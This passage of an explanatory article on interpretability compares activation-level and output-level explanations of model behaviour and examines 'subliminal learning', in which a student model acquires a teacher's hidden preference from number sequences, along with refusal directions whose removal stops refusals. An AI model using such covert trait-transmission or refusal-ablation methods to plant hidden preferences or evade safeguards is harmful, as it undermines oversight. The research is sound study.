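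$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p'(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]\le\epsilon$$

whose final activations are far from any linear transformation of each other.

A simplified version of their construction uses two models that sort pictures into cats, dogs, trucks and ships. Each model's final activation has two entries and a length of one, and it points exactly at the unembedding row for the right answer. These rows have length $\rho$ and lie around a circle, 90 degrees apart. Their order is cat, dog, truck, ship in the first model and cat, truck, dog, ship in the second. For a picture of a cat, the logits are:

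| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $\rho$ | 0 | $-\rho$ | 0 |
| Second model | $\rho$ | $-\rho$ | 0 | 0 |

The KL divergence between the models is 0.13 when $\rho$ is 3 and only 0.0005 when $\rho$ is 10. Both models then give almost all the probability to the right answer, and they differ only in how they rank the very unlikely ones. Yet no linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's. In the first model, the activation for a truck is the negative of the activation for a cat, and a linear map would preserve this. But in the second model, the negative of the cat activation is the activation for a dog.

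In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, a measure of linear similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

They also trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found a similar rearrangement. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one model and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The models performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their output distributions were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

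Closeness under a stricter measure does guarantee similar representations. The 2025 paper introduces the log-likelihood variance distance, which rescales the log-probabilities of each answer by how much they vary, then takes the largest remaining disagreement between the models. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means a match. With 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00012.

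A sequel, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure. It shifts each model's logits so that they average zero and compares them directly:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\|z(x)-z'(x)\|^2.$$

In the example with the four categories, this distance grows from 4.2 to 14.1 as $\rho$ rises from 3 to 10, even though the KL divergence almost vanishes. The paper proves that the mean canonical correlation is at least

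$$1-\frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{M\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their $M$ main directions. A small KL divergence also gives a guarantee if no answer's probability is ever below some $\tau$, because then

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

This is of little use for a language model. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is multiplied by about 760 million.

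The choice of measure made a large difference when the researchers trained image classifiers to imitate another classifier. On pictures of birds, models trained to match the original's probabilities using KL divergence named the class accurately, but linear probes on their activations recovered attributes such as crest color barely more often than chance (3%). For the best models trained to match the logits, probe accuracy came within 17 percentage points of probe accuracy on the original.

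Both papers cover only the activations just before the unembedding, and neither tests language models. They still give a good reason not to claim an output match from KL divergence alone, because very unlikely tokens can carry much of the information about the activations. For example, Todd and colleagues' function vectors mostly failed when rebuilt from the top 100 tokens.

### Many algorithms and one network

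Even with full access to a network, a researcher may not be able to tell which algorithm it uses. The XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR and counted the explanations that fit it.

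They first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that gave every right answer on their own, and found 85. They then labeled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

The count is so high partly because a neuron's activation can fit several gates. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If a researcher counts everything above 0.2 as "true", the neuron computes "or". With a cutoff of 0.6, it computes "and".

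Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for XOR and searched a network for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so perfect interchange-intervention accuracy wasn't enough to tell which algorithm the network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

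These networks are tiny compared with language models, where nobody can list every explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same problem there. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must add up to almost the same output. If the model's top answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, such small differences don't change the answer.

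*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this on small groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Each question took two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba".

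Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the preferred answer in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These totals leave out questions where even the full group had failed to change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 where it had led by more. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

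### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts the behavior and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make the same predictions. A developer who only wants a model to write code could likewise use any of the 800 vectors.

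This response works only for explanations that also agree on new cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can differ without limit on unseen data. Uniqueness also matters more for some purposes, such as preventing a behavior, which requires knowing the alternatives because blocking one of the 800 vectors would leave hundreds of others.

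Explanations that look different may also describe the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors had low cosine similarities but worked through largely the same circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar for a copying task, in which a model is given "A B C D" and later has to continue "A B C" with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using either common or rare tokens and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections, but circuits extracted with one kind of token also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by the circuits for most kinds of token recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect a difference when there is one, as they did in small transformers that used two separate rules.

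Researchers can't assume that explanations that fit equally well describe the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits that differed because of different reasonable choices in the analysis, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

Researchers can narrow the set of explanations by adding requirements. Under the linear approximation, only one of the vectors with a given effect is the shortest. In the greeting example, it is (0.8, 0.4), which also raises the log-odds by 2. Limiting the length to 7 would have excluded the 20-unit coding vectors, although a search with that limit might have found others. But the researcher chooses the length limit, and the model may not normally use the shortest vector. Requiring the simplest circuit has the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation,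 and in their experiments the simplest circuit wasn't unique.

Another such requirement is to limit alignment maps, excluding those flexible enough to fit any algorithm. A more informative requirement is to stay close to what the model does naturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways to do this when moving from one activation to another. One follows naturally occurring activations, the other is based on naturally occurring output distributions, and they led to approximately the same paths. Such agreement is better evidence for a connection between activations and outputs than a match with one freely chosen vector.

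### Tests for alternative explanations

**Perpendicular directions.** The researcher should make the added direction as long as the steering vector and measure its effect both alone and combined with that vector. The comparison should include the unsteered model and cover logits as well as trait scores, since a trait score can miss large changes. Testing random directions shows only whether typical changes to the vector matter. To find out whether a completely different vector could replace it, the researcher has to search for one, as in the experiment with the coding vectors, and test it on prompts that the search didn't use.

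Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, extracted refusal directions in three ways from the same pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Adding each direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful ones, with coherent responses in both cases. This is stricter than testing addition alone, but it still didn't single out one direction in Qwen2.5-3B, where different directions gave comparable control.

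Training with a different random seed can produce a different vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes vectors trained to make a model treat a codename as the thing it stood for (for example, "City 12345" as London). Vectors from different seeds had low cosine similarities. A researcher who finds this should compare the activations that the vectors produce several layers later. In the coding experiment, the vectors were perpendicular at layer 8 but led to very similar activations at layer 16, as the search had required. For circuits, Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

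Testing on new examples of the same kind may not be enough to rule out other explanations, so it helps to test on new kinds of input too. Wang and colleagues' directions controlled refusals of harmful requests, but didn't fully control refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything. Even five directions built from refusals of harmless requests couldn't reliably control the refusals that came from that instruction.

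Swapping in a component's values from another input can also show whether it contains the specific information in the explanation. In a separate experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons that seemed to matter when Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% and had a similar effect on new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost none. But giving the 12 neurons their values from a question about a different capital hardly changed the answer. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they couldn't have determined which city the model named.

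## Reaching and reporting a verdict

An activation-level explanation may pass some of these tests and fail others, and several alternatives may fit equally well. To decide how it relates to the output-level explanation, the researcher needs a standard for when two explanations are equivalent and a record of the assumptions behind the tests.

### Comparing the networks that fit each explanation

Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. An interpretation is an algorithm that people can understand, and an implementation is any network that the algorithm correctly describes.

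Nobody can list every implementation, so their congruity algorithm uses samples. It needs no description of either interpretation. For each of two models, it creates variants by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which shouldn't affect how the model solves it. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. Each round makes two comparisons, one for each model, and counts how often a model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model. If $s$ is the total count after $n$ rounds,

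$$\mathrm{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the models use different algorithms, each should always be closer to its own variant, so $s=2n$ and the congruity is 0. If they share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a congruity near 1. With $n=100$ rounds and a count of $s=150$ out of 200, the congruity is 0.5.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguished them. The average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. An intermediate value within the sorting group makes sense, because sorting in ascending and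 descending order are different algorithms with much in common. Whether two such algorithms are the same explanation depends on how much detail the researcher cares about.

Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use similar circuits, but that the circuits differ between the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers could only guess why.

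The algorithm compares models, so it can't directly compare two explanations of one model. The formal definition does cover this case and suggests an adaptation. For each explanation, the researcher changes everything it treats as irrelevant, then checks whether the other explanation still holds. In the backtracking example, the explanation based on a direction treats the word "wait" as irrelevant, so the researcher would block that word. If the direction still causes backtracking, the modified model fits the explanation based on the direction but not the one based on "wait", so the two explanations aren't equivalent.

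This standard works badly for vague explanations. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most

$$\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\mathrm{repr}}+\text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ is the difference between the two networks' activations and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ. "Something in the activations determines the answer" fits almost any network, so its $\kappa$ is large. Similar activations then guarantee very little.

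### Checking the steps as well as the output

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for a single explanation, which researchers can apply to each of two competing explanations. The researcher divides the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after step $i$ into the explanation's terms, and $\gamma_i$ translates in the other direction. The four main axioms require the following to hold for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs.

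| Axiom | Test | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the network and the explanation separately up to step $i$ | Their states after translation |
| Component equivalence | Start the explanation's step $i$ from the network's own previous state | Their states after translation |
| Prefix replaceability | Replace the network's first $i$ steps with the explanation's | The network's final output |
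| Component replaceability | Replace only step $i$ | The network's final output |

Testing steps one at a time isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on 20%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables makes the formula true. The network first reads the clauses. Then 34 neurons test different assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. The researchers wrote a simple description of the neurons, in which a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one of a set of assignments. They also wrote a more detailed one using decision trees, which allow an assignment to make a neuron less active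 too.

| | Error in the neurons' states | Error in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple description | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Detailed description | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple description predicts the answers better but the neurons' activations worse. A researcher who tested only outputs would prefer it, although it describes less accurately how the network reaches its answers.

Even interventions can fail to distinguish two different explanations. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing an activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network in which one part computes $1/x$ from a positive number $x$, and an incorrect interpretation in which that part stores $x$. Any two inputs with the same $x$ also have the same $1/x$, so the replacement never changes anything. Causal scrubbing therefore gives both the correct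 and incorrect interpretations a perfect score, and so does interchange-intervention accuracy.

The axioms can separate the two interpretations if $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ must be linear. When $x$ is 1, 2 or 4, the network stores 1, 0.5 or 0.25. A linear translation that turns 1 into 1 and 0.5 into 2 would turn 0.25 into 2.5 instead of 4. If the translation can be any function, the axioms again can't separate the two interpretations, but only because the translation itself computes $1/x$.

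The same problem can arise with probabilities and log-odds. One explanation might be that an activation stores the probability of "yes", and another that it stores the log-odds. Each value can be computed from the other, so it may be reasonable to treat these as one explanation in different units, but the researcher should state the conversion and not hide it in an alignment map.

The results also depend on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues tested a network that adds numbers and found an error of about 0.03% when they counted internal states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they rounded one step's values to one decimal place, the error for that step was 100%. A researcher testing an explanation stated in probabilities therefore has to choose a tolerance, such as 0.1 in log-odds, before the test.

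### Disclosing the assumptions

Even a precise test supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, which statisticians call identification assumptions. For example, swapping activations along a direction can change the answer by activating a dormant pathway, in which case the change doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers on model internals should disclose such assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims.

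An audit of ten prominent papers found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five gave a measure of success, such as the effect of an ablation, in place of an argument for why that measure supported the causal claim. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections and counted 19 to 26 papers that made this substitution, depending on the coding rule.

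The larger audit is weak evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles, so they couldn't have found a section on assumptions in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The authors chose the first ten papers deliberately and used a single coder, so the results don't show how common the problem is, but the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts.

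Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. In the main text, authors should list each assumption with the evidence for it, test it or specify what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

Suppose a researcher claims that French examples in a prompt make "chaud" more likely by changing the activation along a direction $v$. The disclosure might include this table.

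| Assumption | Test | Conclusion if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping along $v$ doesn't activate a dormant pathway | Swap the whole component too, and check whether later neurons leave their usual ranges | The model may not normally use $v$ |
| The examples have no other important route | Keep the examples but reset $v$ to its value without them | $v$ explains only part of the shift |
| The log-odds of "chaud" reflect translation | Test other words, answer formats and longer responses | The claim covers only this word or format |

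### Four possible verdicts

The researcher can now choose a verdict from the results.

| Verdict | Evidence required | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Same explanation | The explanations predict the same results for every listed intervention, including ones meant to separate them. Their steps match under a simple translation, and deliberately wrong explanations score clearly worse. | An intervention for which they make different predictions |
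| Two levels of one mechanism | Setting the activation to its natural value produces most of the output shift, and resetting it removes most of the shift. If the output-level explanation concerns a longer response, forcing or blocking the relevant tokens changes the response as predicted. | The shift remains when the activation is reset |
| Rivals | The explanations cover the same behavior and inputs but make incompatible predictions for at least one test. | Evidence that each is true of only part of the effect |
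| Undecided | Nobody has run the test that would separate them, or the result depends on an arbitrary choice, such as which measure to use. | The missing test |

The first verdict requires a step match and the second requires mediation, two of the four grades of sameness. An output match alone leaves the question undecided.

The first verdict will be rare, and its clearest example is a vector added after the last layer. The verdict "rivals" needs care, because two explanations that conflict when each is meant to explain a whole shift may be compatible when each is meant to explain only part of it.

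Like the explanations themselves, a verdict should specify the model, inputs, output measure and interventions it covers.

### A contested case: learning a preference from numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can learn a preference from apparently meaningless data. In the usual experiment, a system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the teacher then writes sequences of numbers. The researchers keep only the answers that consist of numbers and use them to fine-tune a copy of the original model. This student model also came to prefer owls.

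In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues give an output-level explanation. A model has many more tokens than residual-stream dimensions, so some unembedding rows must overlap. Raising the probability of "owl" may therefore also raise that of an unrelated token such as "087". They propose that the teacher writes these entangled numbers more often, the student learns to make them more likely, and this also makes "owl" more likely.

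In one experiment, telling Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the numbers entangled with the animal were also more common in data from the teacher that loved it. When the teacher could choose only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%.

These results show a connection between numbers and animals, but they don't show that the connection comes from the unembedding. A number in the prompt affects the answer through every layer. An internal direction for loving owls could also make certain numbers more common. Excluding unlikely tokens removes much more than the entangled numbers, so the drop to 28% can't be attributed to those numbers alone.

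In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested the role of the unembedding more directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between an animal's and a number's unembedding rows had an average correlation of only 0.19 with how strongly a prompt about the number promoted the animal, and in the 70B model the correlation was 0.11. In two small Qwen models, which split three-digit numbers into separate digits, the probabilities of whole numbers showed no positive association with those of animals. But Velmurugan studied prompts, not training, so these results don't establish how a student learns a preference.

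Experiments on training raise stronger objections. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found students still learned the preference when the training data contained no entangled tokens. Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the effect to positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. This is also an output-level explanation, but it is compatible with an internal direction because it concerns which tokens carry the information. Blank and colleagues add that a student that has learned to love cats never names the cat as its least favorite animal, which seems inconsistent with a general increase in the probability of "cat". It would help to know how often the original model gives that answer.

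### Explaining the preference by an internal direction

Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's system prompt works like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. For number prompts $x$, they define

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait},x)-h(\text{neutral},x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral},x)-h(\text{neutral},x)\big],$$

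where $h$ is an activation in the original model and "trait" and "neutral" are system prompts. During training on a prompted teacher's numbers, the student's activations moved increasingly in the direction of $v_{\text{teacher}}$.

They then intervened on both models, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers, students learned almost none of the preference. When they instead steered an unprompted teacher with $v_{\text{teacher}}$, its numbers transmitted the preference. In the trained student, resetting the activation along $v_{\text{student}}$ to its original value removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer the same ones that the vector could make the original model prefer (a rank correlation of 0.75).

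This is good evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't rule out entangled tokens. Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ probably also makes "owl" less likely while the teacher writes, so both explanations predict less transfer. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the direction doesn't explain all of the student's preference.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found evidence against a single vector in Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Students of steered teachers closely copied the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers didn't, even though they learned similar preferences. The researchers also froze the original model and trained only a steering vector on the numbers. This worked with numbers from steered teachers but not from prompted ones.

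The conflict between the two studies is less clear than it seems. Hadley and Gultepe made their vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used prompts about loving an animal. Thinking about cats and preferring them may correspond to different directions. The studies also measured the students' activations at different tokens. These differences could explain the low cosine similarity, but not why a newly trained vector failed, because that vector could take any direction, though only at one layer and with the same value at every token.

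The preference may depend on a direction that the student uses only in certain contexts. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student, under its default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. At the best setting, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt but 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model. For cats and eagles, applying the learned changes only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect. A vector added everywhere would not depend on the prompt in this way.

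Nief and colleagues also copied the outputs of a trained student's early MLPs into a model without the preference. This reproduced the preference at many token positions, but not at the last token before the answer. The information therefore had to pass through attention, so the direct path from these layers to the unembedding can't explain the preference. Overlapping unembedding rows could still matter after attention has moved the information.

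LoRA's small weight updates may also matter. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues report the same. A later post cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes part of this, arguing that the effect occurs at every LoRA rank (the size of the update) with the right learning rate and enough data.

### When overlapping tokens do matter

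Overlap between unembedding rows can transmit a preference in other settings. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students to imitate a teacher's outputs but excluded a target name from the training loss. The students' probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average. Removing the overlap between the name's unembedding row and those of related tokens almost eliminated the effect, while random edits of the same size did not.

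For sycophancy, however, the effect depended mainly on the rest of the network. Madl concludes that the route depends on both the trait and the training method. A result for names alone therefore does not show how a preference for owls passes through numbers.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found that output tokens play an important role. Its students were trained on the teacher's ten highest token probabilities at each position. Excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the transfer of a preference for bears. Unlike students trained only on written numbers, these students could learn from the teacher's probabilities for animal names.

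*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training only the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, increased transfer more than training only the unembedding matrix. This fits the idea that training acts like a new system prompt, but it isn't strong evidence against entangled tokens, because unembedding rows can overlap even if training leaves them unchanged.

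### The verdict on the number experiments

For preferences learned from numbers, the main tests give the following results.

| Test | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude entangled numbers from the training data | Students still learn the preference | These numbers aren't necessary |
| Remove the direction while the teacher writes | Almost no transfer | Compatible with both explanations |
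| Reset the direction in the trained student | More than half of the preference disappears | The direction explains much of the preference in Qwen |
| Train one vector on a prompted teacher's numbers | No reliable transfer in Gemma 2B or Llama-3.1-8B | One fixed vector may not be enough in these models |
| Stop the teacher's final activations from promoting "owl" | Missing | Would test whether overlap with "owl" changes the numbers |
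| Use the same vector recipe and token positions in all the models | Missing | Would help explain why the two studies disagree |

The two explanations aren't the same, because they make different predictions about what happens when the entangled numbers are excluded. If Zur and colleagues' explanation is that these numbers are necessary, it competes with the internal-direction explanation, and the evidence is against it. But Zur and colleagues leave open that other mechanisms contribute. If the claim is only that overlapping tokens are one way the direction changes the numbers, the verdict is undecided, and the two explanations could be two levels of one mechanism.

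The missing test on "owl" could settle this for a given model. While the prompted teacher writes numbers, the researcher would take its final activation and reset the components along the unembedding rows for "owl" and its variants to their values without the prompt. Because this happens after the last layer, it would remove only the changes in number probabilities that come from promoting "owl". The researcher would then train one student on these numbers and another on numbers from a teacher given a random reset of the same size.

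If only the first student failed to learn the preference, the direction would be changing the numbers through its overlap with "owl", and the verdict would be that the two explanations describe one mechanism at two levels. If both students learned it equally well, the direction would have to change the numbers in some other way.
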